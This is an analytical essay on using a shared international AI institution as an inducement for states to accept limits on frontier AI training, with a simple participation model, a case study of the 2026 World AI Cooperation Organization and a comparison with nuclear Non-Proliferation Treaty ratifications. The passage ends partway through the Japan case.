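# A shared international AI institution as an inducement to accept limits on frontier AI

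## How an inducement works and what a shared AI institution could offer

A risk agreement is an agreement between states that limits the development or spread of a dangerous technology. Since 2023, researchers have drafted several for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A state that signs one gives something up and may ask for something in return. An inducement is a benefit that a state gets only if it joins an agreement and keeps to it.

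One possible inducement is a shared institution that several states own or govern and that gives its members training, research access or joint facilities. The offering state provides the inducement, and the recipient state accepts limits in return. No state has yet accepted binding limits on frontier AI in exchange for a place in such an institution, so arguments about this approach rely on theory and comparisons with other technologies.

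### What states would give up

Most proposals regulate AI through compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that developers need to train and run AI systems. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so inspectors can count them. Proposals usually measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, written in FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Crossing the threshold usually triggers audits and outside oversight. Some proposals would allow work above a higher threshold only inside a single international laboratory, which would make the shared institution part of the limit as well as part of the reward.

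A much stricter draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superhuman AI to threaten human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of more than 16 top-end chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. It would also outlaw some research into better algorithms. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed ceiling.

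The United States and China would have to sign first, because they lead. But limits on the leaders alone would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that somebody else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts with a larger group, the NATO states and China, and expects them to press everyone else to join. So even countries that have never trained a large model would eventually be asked to join.

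Some countries would give up far more than others by accepting limits. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, give away the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and hurt both industry and financial markets. Finke, who puts the American lead over China at around seven months, adds that governments would lose some sovereignty. They change their minds about AI faster than about most things, so they will be wary of a treaty they cannot easily leave. Hardly any of this affects a country without a data centre big enough to reach the threshold. Such a country gives up the right to build at the frontier some day and takes on some paperwork. A government that has announced a national AI programme would also lose standing by publicly giving up the right to build the most advanced AI.

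### What the institution would provide

Training could mean university places, technical courses, or a few years' work alongside experienced engineers. Research access could cover datasets, training methods, time on large computers and perhaps supervised use of advanced models. Joint facilities are laboratories or data centres members pay for and run together. The usual comparison is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where states pooled money for machines that few of them could have afforded alone. Some existing bodies, including the World AI Cooperation Organization of 2026, already have part of this remit.

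The wider term for all this is benefit sharing, which means efforts to widen international access to AI's resources, finished systems or financial proceeds. This three-part classification is the standard one, and it comes from *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The resources are the compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods that go into building AI.

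A shared institution falls mostly under resources. Training adds skilled people, and GovAI lists a CERN-style pool of compute as an example of a resource. The institution also falls under access only where members can use the offering state's advanced models.

The main alternatives to a shared AI institution as an inducement are cash, a revenue share, and a compute quota. Cash counts as financial proceeds, at least when AI earnings pay for it. So does a revenue share, a promised fraction of the income from AI, which could be worth a great deal or very little depending on how the industry does. A compute quota, a guaranteed or maximum amount of compute allotted to a state, counts as a resource, as the institution does. A government decides what to run on its own quota, while a member of a joint facility has to apply for time under shared rules.

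Cash is hard for the institution to match because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, a recipient can spend it on AI or on anything else, and may therefore prefer it to goods or services of equal value. So a dollar's worth of training is worth at most a dollar to a state that could have bought the training itself. The institution can offer more than cash only by supplying things a state can't buy, such as chips under export controls or the know-how people gain by working in the same room. Even then, the recipient loses some of the value when the people it trains leave. Reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still working there in 2022, which suggests that a training programme can end up staffing the offering state's own companies. Compute is also of little use without engineers, so an institution that supplies only one of the two may deliver less than its budget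 implies.

### The participation condition

An offer works if joining leaves a state better off, by its own reckoning, than staying out. This is the participation condition, and a simple version of it reads:

p × V + R ≥ L

V is the value of the offer beyond what the state could get elsewhere. If courses and computing time at the institution are worth $40 million a year to a government, and that government could get a quarter of that value from universities, cloud companies or another patron, V is $30 million a year.

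The recipient believes with probability p that the offering state will deliver. Even if the offering state is sincere, p can be low because of what other governments did twenty years ago.

R is the reduction in risk that comes from the state's own decision to join. If thirty countries restrict their laboratories, a thirty-first is safer whether or not it joins, so that safety does not count towards R. States that would all gain from common rules may therefore still try to avoid them. Dennis and colleagues think conditional benefits could help to solve this collective action problem.

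L is what a government loses by accepting the limits, including standing. The offer itself can increase L if the government sees it as a consolation prize, a lesser substitute for what it is asked to give up. A proud government may feel that accepting such an offer in public confirms its second-rank status.

Only excludable benefits, those that members can withhold from states outside the agreement, count towards V. If the institution puts its lectures online, or releases a model that anyone may download, a government that stays out gets them too. These benefits may do a lot of good, but they give no government a reason to sign. An inducement is therefore hard to reconcile with the view in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) that everyone has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology.

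The members also need to be able to stop the benefit after a state has joined, or the benefit gives that state no reason to comply. A provider can switch off cloud computing, but the members cannot take back training, because a government that leaves the agreement keeps its engineers and what they have learned.

### A worked example with three invented states

The figures below, in millions of dollars a year, are made up and only illustrate how the condition works. All three states get the same offer, worth $30 million a year more than their outside options, and each thinks the benefits are 60 per cent likely to arrive.

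| State (invented) | V | p | R | L | p × V + R | Joins? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No frontier programme | 30 | 0.6 | 1 | 10 | 19 | Yes |
| Ambitious middle power | 30 | 0.6 | 100 | 2,000 | 118 | No |
| Leading AI state | 30 | 0.6 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 20,018 | No |

The state with no frontier programme joins because the limits hardly constrain it. It was not going to train a model above the threshold this decade, so it gains $18 million in expected benefits in return for accepting some reporting duties and giving up the option to train such a model in the distant future.

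For the middle power the same $18 million is a rounding error. It has a national AI company, a half-built data centre and a minister who has promised a place in the top five. With p at 0.6 it would take an offer of about $3.2 billion a year to bring it in. The leading state would want more than $130 billion. (In practice a leading state is more likely to be paying for the institution than receiving from it, which makes the sum worse.)

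The size of the offer is hypothetical but plausible. Dennis and colleagues mention a $100 million American pledge for AI capacity and access across the developing world, and cite a forecast that the compute for a single training run could cost as much as $1 billion by 2027.

The state with no programme breaks even at p = 0.3. If it expects delivery only one time in five because of past disappointments, the left side comes to 0.2 × 30 + 1 = 7, which is less than 10, and it stays out of an agreement that would require it to give up almost nothing. Raising p doesn't change the middle power's decision at this scale, since even complete trust yields only 130 against 2,000. Trust can change that decision when the offer is much larger. At V = 3,000, the middle power refuses if p is 0.6 (the total is 1,900) and accepts if p is 0.7 (2,200).

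R could be much larger if the middle power is the last serious holdout and the other states will abandon the agreement unless it signs. Its signature would then secure a great deal of safety, and R might rise from 100 to 1,990. In that case the small institution would change the outcome, because 1,990 + 18 is just over 2,000. But if R were 2,100, the state would join without the institution. An offer worth $18 million in expectation can change the decision only of a government already within $18 million of signing.

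The same goes for the leading state, with larger numbers. If its leaders became convinced that an unrestrained race might end in catastrophe, and that signing would bring in their main rival, R could rise to 120,000 and they would sign with or without a training centre. Finke similarly argues that governments that believe more strongly in large-scale AI risk will care less about sovereignty, which would also lower L. Leading states probably decide mainly on their view of the danger.

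The formula's obvious weakness is that it assumes a large enough V can make up for any loss. Some governments may be unwilling to give up any of their standing, however large V is.

### The case for tying benefits to safety, and the objections

Dennis and colleagues argue that sharing AI's benefits could persuade countries to accept safety rules. A country with a weak AI industry may suspect that the rules will keep it weak, and so evade them or refuse to sign. If access to the benefits depends on taking part, refusing means going without them. Dennis and colleagues cite similar bargains in other fields, above all the nuclear one, and "Chips for Peace" proposes an American-led coalition that would apply the idea to AI. Dennis and colleagues also argue that a state that can count on a share of a winning rival's gains has less to fear from losing, and so less reason to take risks to win. These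 arguments are plausible, but for frontier AI they still rest on analogy.

The same paper lists five challenges: benefit sharing may be redundant, intractable or risky, the leading states' geopolitical goals may constrain it, and those states may use it to coerce others. Most of these correspond directly to terms in the participation condition.

The redundancy objection is that V is small if markets spread AI anyway, because the institution then adds little. Open models such as Meta's Llama 2 have been downloaded hundreds of millions of times in more than 150 countries, and the price of using leading models has fallen steadily. But access was still far from equal in early 2025, when moderate monthly use of one leading model cost about 9 per cent of monthly output per head in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. The objection is strongest for introductory training and ordinary model access,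 which are easy to find elsewhere, and much weaker for large amounts of scarce compute.

The problem is hard to solve because of p, the probability that the promise will be kept. Rich countries promised long ago to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 exceeded that target. A country promised machine time has no court in which to enforce the promise. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) finds that other attempts to share benefits have gone no better. Poorer countries have handed over genetic resources for medical research and usually did not get the resulting products. The United Nations called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, but most poorer countries still lag far behind in space technology. The article is a short opinion piece and does not measure how often such schemes fail, but a finance ministry estimating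 p would probably reason from similar examples.

The leading states' other goals can weaken the offer before anyone makes it. Their governments already restrict exports of advanced chips, and they will want to share less as AI becomes more strategically important. They may end up offering only what they consider harmless to share.

Coercion raises L. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways a leading state could coerce others. It could impose new trade controls and then offer to relax them in exchange for concessions, even though the market would have spread the technology without the controls. Or it could share generously at first, wait until hospitals and ministries rely on its systems, and then threaten to cut them off. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect benefit sharing on its present course to reinforce the dominance of the United States and China for similar reasons. The ability to cut off a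 benefit makes it excludable, but also makes it threatening. Permanently handing over hardware and skills would reassure the recipient but leave the offering state with little leverage.

### Whether sharing makes a race more dangerous

The objection about risk concerns the sign of R. An institution that teaches frontier methods narrows the gap between the leader and the rest, which might intensify the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a narrower gap does so under some conditions but not others.

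In the model, two states compete to be the first to use a powerful new technology. Their knowledge grows by chance over time. In each round, a state can deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, and a disaster gives both states −1. The number e is between 0 and 1 and measures the enmity between the states. The more they dread each other's victory, the closer e is to 1.

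When enmity is moderate, or the lagging state has little chance anyway, that state does not deploy. Helping it catch up makes it an active competitor, which raises the shared risk. When enmity is high and the lagging state is fairly capable, it is already taking risks with technology it only half understands. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the state can get the same performance more safely and becomes more careful. On this model, sharing frontier methods with a capable but only mildly hostile middle power could be a mistake. Sharing them with a desperate rival close behind could reduce the danger, though it is hard to imagine any government doing so.

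Joint safety research can also backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' low-enmity examples, both states hold back from using the most powerful version of the technology when the chance of disaster per attempt is above roughly 20 per cent, but always use it when the chance is below about 17 per cent. A modest safety improvement across that range makes the race as a whole more dangerous, even though each attempt is safer. The effect disappears once the technology is safe enough that both states would deploy it fully anyway.

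Neither result settles the question for a risk agreement, because the model does not include one. A recipient that keeps to its limits is not racing, so the danger is that a state learns what it can and then cheats or leaves. Stafford and colleagues also caution against reading their results as general advice to widen or narrow gaps.

A companion model in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) does include a bargain, in which the leader shares technology with a laggard that agrees to stay out of the race for the decisive breakthrough. (The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology.) Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

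Sharing technology can sustain a deal where cash fails. When a leader pays a laggard to do no research, the gap widens every year until the laggard is too far behind to threaten anyone, and the leader can stop paying. Expecting this, the laggard plans to resume racing before that point. The leader expects that too, so the deal fails before it starts. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to stay credible, which gives it a reason to believe in future deliveries and so raises p in the participation condition. Sharing has this advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the big breakthrough is probably a long way off. Under other assumptions, only cash works. Stafford and Trager also find that a technology bargain can sometimes survive when one side cannot monitor the other at all.

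In their model, when ordinary AI progress is fairly valuable and the stakes of the breakthrough are high, a bargain is possible only if the leader's gap over the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, the gap had to be exactly two steps. At one step the laggard preferred to race, and at three or more the leader saw no need to share. A leader may therefore have the least reason to offer an inducement to a state with no frontier programme, even though a modest institution could win that state over. The exception is a leader that fears the accidents such a state might cause by trying to build the technology alone.

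## The World AI Cooperation Organization of 2026

In 2026 China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) largely for countries with no frontier programme, although a leading state may have little reason to reward them. WAICO, based in Shanghai, is the closest thing yet to a shared institution for AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. For the next twelve months no government formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). On 16 July 2026, the eve of the next conference, 29 states signed the founding agreement.

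Eight more states signed at the end of July. By 9 November, China's Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Three days earlier, China had become the first state to ratify the agreement. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November, according to *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026).

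### Who joined and who stayed out

SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, listed WAICO's first 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia (including Russia) | China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Oman | Vietnam, Iran, Brunei |
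| Africa | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Mozambique, Zambia, Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

China is the only member that trains models close to the frontier. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa have sizeable technology industries and ambitions of their own, but most other members have limited technical capabilities. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members account for nearly half the world's territory and population. China makes up a large part of that population, and Russia a large part of the territory.

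The United States is missing, and so are Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, India, Israel and every member of the European Union. Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also stayed out, though all three have spent heavily on AI and do plenty of business with China. Only 13 of Africa's 54 states signed. (The ministry did not name the 38th member, so one of these absentees may have joined since August.)

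### What China has offered

The most concrete benefits come from China. Xi Jinping announced them in a speech the day after the signing, and *从人工智能“时代之问”，到29国签署协定* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, lists three. China will provide 5,000 places on specialised AI training courses for developing countries over five years. It will build AI application centres for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. It will also help 30 countries adopt Mazu, an AI system for weather warnings.

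Huxiu's commentator wants the organisation to help developing countries get affordable computing power, but Xi's three pledges don't include any. For many recipients, computing power would be more valuable than what he pledged. The commentary quotes World Bank figures for June 2025 on colocation data centres, where companies rent space for their servers. High-income countries had 77 per cent of the world's capacity, and low-income countries had less than 0.1 per cent.

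Xi promised places, centres and installations but did not attach a sum of money to them. In August SESEC reported that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance. In November the Foreign Ministry was still talking about bringing it into operation, so WAICO is unlikely to have delivered much by then. Other Chinese institutions can move sooner. Fudan University, also in Shanghai, said in July that it had launched a programme for visiting scholars from the Global South.

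The training offer is small once many countries share it. Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year, or about eight for each of some 130 developing countries. If China reserved every place for the other 37 members, each would get 27 a year. Assuming an invented but generous price of $20,000 a place, those 27 would be worth $540,000 a year, less than a fiftieth of the $30 million offer in the worked example above. Even so, 27 more AI specialists might matter to a small state that has only a few dozen.

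The main benefits are not restricted to WAICO members, though. Xi offered the training places to developing countries in general and the centres to regional groupings, many of whose members have not joined WAICO. India belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, Singapore to ASEAN, Saudi Arabia to the Arab League and Nigeria to the African Union. None of the four was on the August list, but all could presumably use a centre.

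Each member gets a place on the Council, which makes the organisation's decisions. WAICO's three stated priorities are capacity building, support for the UN's work on AI, and matching countries that need AI with those that supply it. The matching may bring members business contacts, and China's companies stand to gain from it. Huxiu's commentator says that whoever trains local staff, adapts systems to local data and maintains them will get deepest into a country's industries and public services. That gives China a commercial reason to help states that don't threaten its position in AI.

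### What members agreed to limit

The agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization almost certainly places no limits on its members' frontier AI. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the agreement commits the body to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". SESEC reports that it also provides for a Council, a Secretariat, respect for national sovereignty and membership open to any state. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of post-Soviet communications ministries, lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. None of the three mentions a ceiling on training runs, inspections or any other restriction on what a member may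 build. A binding limit on frontier AI would have been the first in the world, so it is unlikely that all three would have left it out.

Common standards could constrain members a little, because a government that adopts WAICO's standards may find it harder to buy systems built to other standards. But this would limit its choice of suppliers without capping how powerful a system it may train.

L is therefore close to zero in the participation condition. A state will join for any benefit, however small, so the 38 signatures are weak evidence of what those states would give up in exchange for training. Kenya, for example, might accept strict limits in return for a modest training centre, or it might leave as soon as anyone proposed them, and its signature is consistent with either.

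The signatures do show at least that a leading AI power can gather more than three dozen governments around a new institution in about a year. They include proud, fairly large states such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which evidently did not find it humiliating to join a body whose first task is to build up its weaker members. But these states gave up nothing in return, so they had little reason to see the offer as a consolation prize.

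The countries that stayed out may be more informative than those that joined. India and Saudi Arabia did not join, even though membership would not have required them to limit any laboratory. If they stayed out because they dislike the host or see no value in membership, a version of WAICO that also restricted their AI programmes would appeal to them even less. Their absence is weak evidence of such objections, because governments are slow, membership remains open and the Council can admit non-members as observers. They may also have seen that they would get most of the benefits without joining.

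### Why states signed

The public explanations are mostly about inclusion. Xi called the organisation an answer to the call of the Global South, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and predicted that the body could become a leading institution in shaping AI. According to *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the organisation should help prevent digital inequality, which the AI race could worsen. RCC welcomed it as a step towards rules that take account of countries still building their digital capacity.

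Some of this is surely sincere. The gap in data centres is enormous, and several governments sent the ministers who would have to close it. Togo's minister for digital transformation and Brunei's minister for transport and communications both signed. Brazil's minister for management and innovation in public services, Esther Dweck, attended the July ceremony, according to a photo caption in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). These officials want working systems and people who can run them. But the wish for training alone can't explain the membership list, because the training is open to non-members and most of Africa didn't sign.

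Alignment with China explains part of the list. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, Venezuela, Nicaragua and Myanmar are all on poor terms with Washington and have few other potential partners. Казаков notes that Russia's Foreign Ministry has described AI as a further area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing. Alignment is a poor explanation for Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, since all three also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which Western governments set up and SESEC treats as WAICO's counterpart. Vietnam, Indonesia, Kenya and Georgia also maintain relations with both sides.

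The simplest explanation for why states like these signed is that joining requires almost nothing of them and gives them a vote if WAICO's standards later become important. The second round of signatures fits this explanation. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that five of the eight states signed at one meeting with an assistant foreign minister. Six of the eight, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed through diplomats already posted to Beijing. This is only a hint, since ambassadors sign serious treaties too, but governments don't usually announce a major change in technology policy this way.

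A government can hold all three motives at once, but they would lead to different behaviour if the organisation ever asks for limits. A state that mainly wants capacity would weigh the limits against the courses and machines on offer. A state that joined to align itself with Beijing would probably do whatever it expected Beijing to reward. A state that joined for the seat would stay for the negotiations but sign only if the limits did it no harm.

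### Distrust of the host

China founded and hosts the organisation and provides its main benefits. It also handles the paperwork, so Russia's Foreign Ministry has to notify the Chinese government that Russia has accepted the agreement. *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, an article in the Indian magazine Outlook Business, described the original proposal as a counterweight to Western rule-making. SESEC, a European standards project, compares the organisation to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether members will get real pluralism or end up adopting Chinese-led standards. SESEC has its own stake in that question, but recipients should worry about it too, because a ministry that trains its staff on one country's systems will find it expensive to switch.

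Chinese officials present the organisation as independent, open to everyone and run by "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit". The Foreign Ministry says it wants more countries to join and will focus on practical help for the Global South. The organisation also benefits from its connection to the UN, whose Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and called the body a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023.

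This answers the worry about formal control better than the worry about dependence. A Council in which every member had an equal vote could overrule China on a standard, but it couldn't make China pay for a course or keep Mazu running. The Huxiu commentary, which is friendly to the project, argues that a country that can only use other people's AI loses its freedom to choose, and that foreign suppliers may change their terms. It proposes judging Mazu by whether local staff can keep it going after the outside team leaves. If they can, China would have less to threaten the recipient with.

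### The United Nations as an alternative

A UN programme would avoid the problem of a single host, and developing countries were asking for help through the UN before WAICO existed. In September 2025 the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China, Russia, India, Pakistan and four Central Asian states, issued a declaration on AI. It backed the UN's core role and welcomed the UN resolution on capacity building, according to GMT8 Press' *Declaration of the Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation* (2025). Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces the more practical requests, which include shared AI infrastructure, training, exchanges between universities and access to research results. The infrastructure cooperation was to include joint work on applications "on a voluntary basis". A group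 led by China and Russia can't speak for all developing countries, but except for the expensive infrastructure, its requests match what WAICO later said it would do.

The UN has so far been better at organising discussion. It has set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before the WAICO signing. The Dialogue covers capacity building, safety, open models and human oversight. Huxiu's commentator thinks these bodies can state principles and assess risks but can't run multi-year projects, and that WAICO should run them instead.

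Money is the obvious difficulty. In 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI to pay for things like skills and computing in poorer countries, and in February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion for it. If donors paid in full and the UN spent the money over five years, 130 countries would each get about $4.6 million a year, roughly thirty times the value of eight Chinese training places at $20,000 each. But the $3 billion is only a target, while China's places have at least been promised by a government that can afford them. As proposed, the fund is ordinary development aid, and countries would not have to accept limits on frontier AI to receive it.

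Governments discussed limits at the UN in September 2026, separately from any offer of benefits. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, summarises the week. Twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Guterres called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Neither Finland nor Norway belongs to WAICO. An inducement would have to connect limits with benefits, so that the states asking for restraint also had something to offer the states that China is courting.

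### Whether free offers weaken conditional ones

China's offer could make that harder, because free training from China is one of the outside options that reduce V. In the worked example, the state with no frontier programme is offered benefits worth $30 million a year and joins as long as V is at least $15 million. A free alternative would therefore change its decision only if it supplied more than $15 million a year of the same benefits.

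WAICO's twenty-seven training places, valued at $540,000, would lower V only from 30 to about 29.5, and the state would still join. If China gave away computing time worth $20 million a year, V would drop to 10. The left side of the condition would then be 0.6 × 10 + 1 = 7, less than the 10 the state would lose, so it would refuse. WAICO's present offer is therefore probably too small to undermine anyone else's, but free compute on a large scale could do so. A Chinese substitute would also make it easier for a state to ignore the conditions attached to American chips and models.

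Free training from one country could even make another country's later conditional offer more attractive. A government that has sent a few hundred people on Chinese courses may value a compute quota more, because it now has people who can use it. This depends on the second offer being something other than training, since a new training centre with conditions attached would compete directly with the free courses.

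Expectations may matter more than the arithmetic. A government that has received training without conditions is likely to resent a later condition on something it already had, which would raise L. China's record will also affect p. If China delivers the 5,000 places and the centres, recipients will have some reason to believe the next promise of this kind. Otherwise, a government offering a real bargain in 2030 will have to persuade recipients who remember that this promise wasn't kept.

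China could add its own conditions later. When its training pledge runs out in 2031, it could choose to renew it only for states that accept limits. The Council can also set up working groups, and one might draft safety rules. But no such conditions had been proposed when members joined, and most of what they receive now doesn't depend on membership, so China would first need a way to withhold the benefits from states that refuse. Even then, a recipient could turn to the United States, just as it can turn to China when American terms are too strict. A conditional offer would be much harder to undercut if China and the United States made it together.

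## Nuclear assistance and the decision to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China provides free AI training without asking recipients to accept limits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, by contrast combined a limit with a promise of technology, and nearly every state has joined it. Scholars disagree about whether the promise of technology persuaded states to join. In the best-documented cases, governments mostly feared losing reactors and fuel they were counting on.

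### What the treaty promised

Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. Under Article III, they accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to confirm that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. In return, Article IV affirms the "inalienable right" of all parties to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and, as Cleary notes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, commits them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI also commits the nuclear-armed members to pursue disarmament, a promise other members have long accused them of ignoring.

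Article IV is loosely worded for an inducement. It names no quantity, price or date, so each supplier decides how much exchange is possible. It also doesn't forbid suppliers from helping states outside the treaty. A reactor that a government could buy without joining therefore added nothing to V in the participation condition.

### The agency and the suppliers

Article IV covers two quite different kinds of help. One is the IAEA's technical cooperation projects, which provide training, visiting experts and equipment. These are the closest nuclear equivalent of a shared AI institution, because member states jointly govern and fund the agency. Most of the projects are modest. According to Gregory (1995), *Egypt's Nuclear Program*, the agency helped Egypt install a radiation monitoring system at its small research reactor between 1987 and 1989. In 1989 it sent an expert to help local staff build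 an imaging system, and the following year an Egyptian specialist went to France and Yugoslavia for training.

Individual states and their companies supply the expensive forms of nuclear assistance, reactors and uranium fuel. In 1981, Egypt wanted American reactors with about 2,000 megawatts of generating capacity, a thousand times the rating of its research reactor. A country that runs power reactors on imported fuel also needs deliveries for decades, whereas a training course lasts a few months.

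A government that wanted only the IAEA's courses and advisers could apply for them and keep open the option of building nuclear weapons. The agency dates from 1957, before the treaty, and has its own membership. India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the agency but have never joined the treaty. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) nonetheless describes the agency's assistance as part of the central bargain, in which states receive help in exchange for not seeking the bomb.

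### Italy, South Korea and Japan after India's test

In May 1974 India, which had refused to sign the treaty, exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. Italy, South Korea and Japan had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and all three ratified it within about two years. In *The smiling Buddha effect*, O'Mahoney (2020) used declassified American telegrams and memoranda to work out why.

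The United States had not been pressing other states to join the treaty, and in 1969 President Nixon had ordered that there be no "arm twisting" over it. After the test, Fred Ikle, who ran the American arms control agency, wanted to concentrate on Italy and Japan. They were already close to a decision, so making nuclear deliveries depend on membership might be enough to persuade them to join.

Two senior officials in Italy's foreign ministry, Roberto Gaja and Roberto Ducci, wanted to delay or avoid ratification. Ducci had noticed that the United States went on supplying states outside the treaty, and he saw no sign that delay would reduce Italy's fuel supply. American diplomats tried to make him doubt this by hinting that supplies would be more secure after ratification, and that American export credits for Italian power stations might depend on it. The oil embargo of October 1973 had left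 Italy short of energy, and its state electricity company was looking for help to finance four nuclear plants. The Canadians were blunter when Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau visited Rome in March 1975, and promised only to consider Italy's request for uranium once Italy had ratified.

Italy asked for a waiver that would bring the safeguards agreement between the IAEA and Euratom, the European atomic energy community, into force without Italian ratification. This would have given Italy the inspections its suppliers required while letting it stay outside the treaty. The Americans and Europeans understood this and refused, and Italy formally ratified on 2 May 1975. Prime Minister Aldo Moro told the Italian ambassador in Tokyo that Western suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned" their uranium deliveries on ratification. This is better evidence than most of the American telegrams, since Moro was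 explaining the decision to an Italian diplomat and had no need to please Washington. Gaja and Ducci never changed their minds, but the pressure worked because it brought the question to the attention of the politicians above them.

West Germany and the Netherlands ratified on the same day, but both parliaments had approved the treaty before India's test. The American pressure campaign that followed the test therefore can't be the reason they ratified, although some histories credit it for these ratifications too.

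South Korea is a harder case, because its president, Park Chung Hee, was trying to build nuclear weapons. In late 1973 his government had adopted a $2 billion plan to develop the capability within a decade. On 6 January 1975 Canada's foreign minister wrote that Canada would sell South Korea a CANDU power reactor only if South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Korean diplomats in Vienna had met any mention of the treaty with "little more than blank stare", as an American ambassador put it, but by mid-January they were asking about safeguards. On 23 January ministers met and recommended accepting Canada's condition, and by 26 February a Canadian diplomat had learned confidentially that Park had agreed.

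Several scholars had credited South Korea's ratification to pressure from the United States Senate, where a resolution of 7 March proposed delaying a loan for another Korean reactor. On O'Mahoney's chronology, the resolution came too late to explain the decision, though Seoul may have believed that American worries lay behind the Canadian letter. South Korea ratified the treaty on 23 April, but Park's weapons programme continued until December 1976, when American threats and a lack of technical progress ended it. Canada's reactor had secured ratification and a commitment to inspections from a government that was still trying to acquire nuclear weapons.

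The United States first had to undo its own advice to Japan. Nixon told Prime Minister Eisaku Sato in January 1972 that Japan "might take its time" over ratification to keep potential enemies, evidently China, worried. His adviser Henry Kissinger repeated the message privately the next year. Word spread, and Japanese opponents of the treaty argued that Washington didn't want Japan to join.

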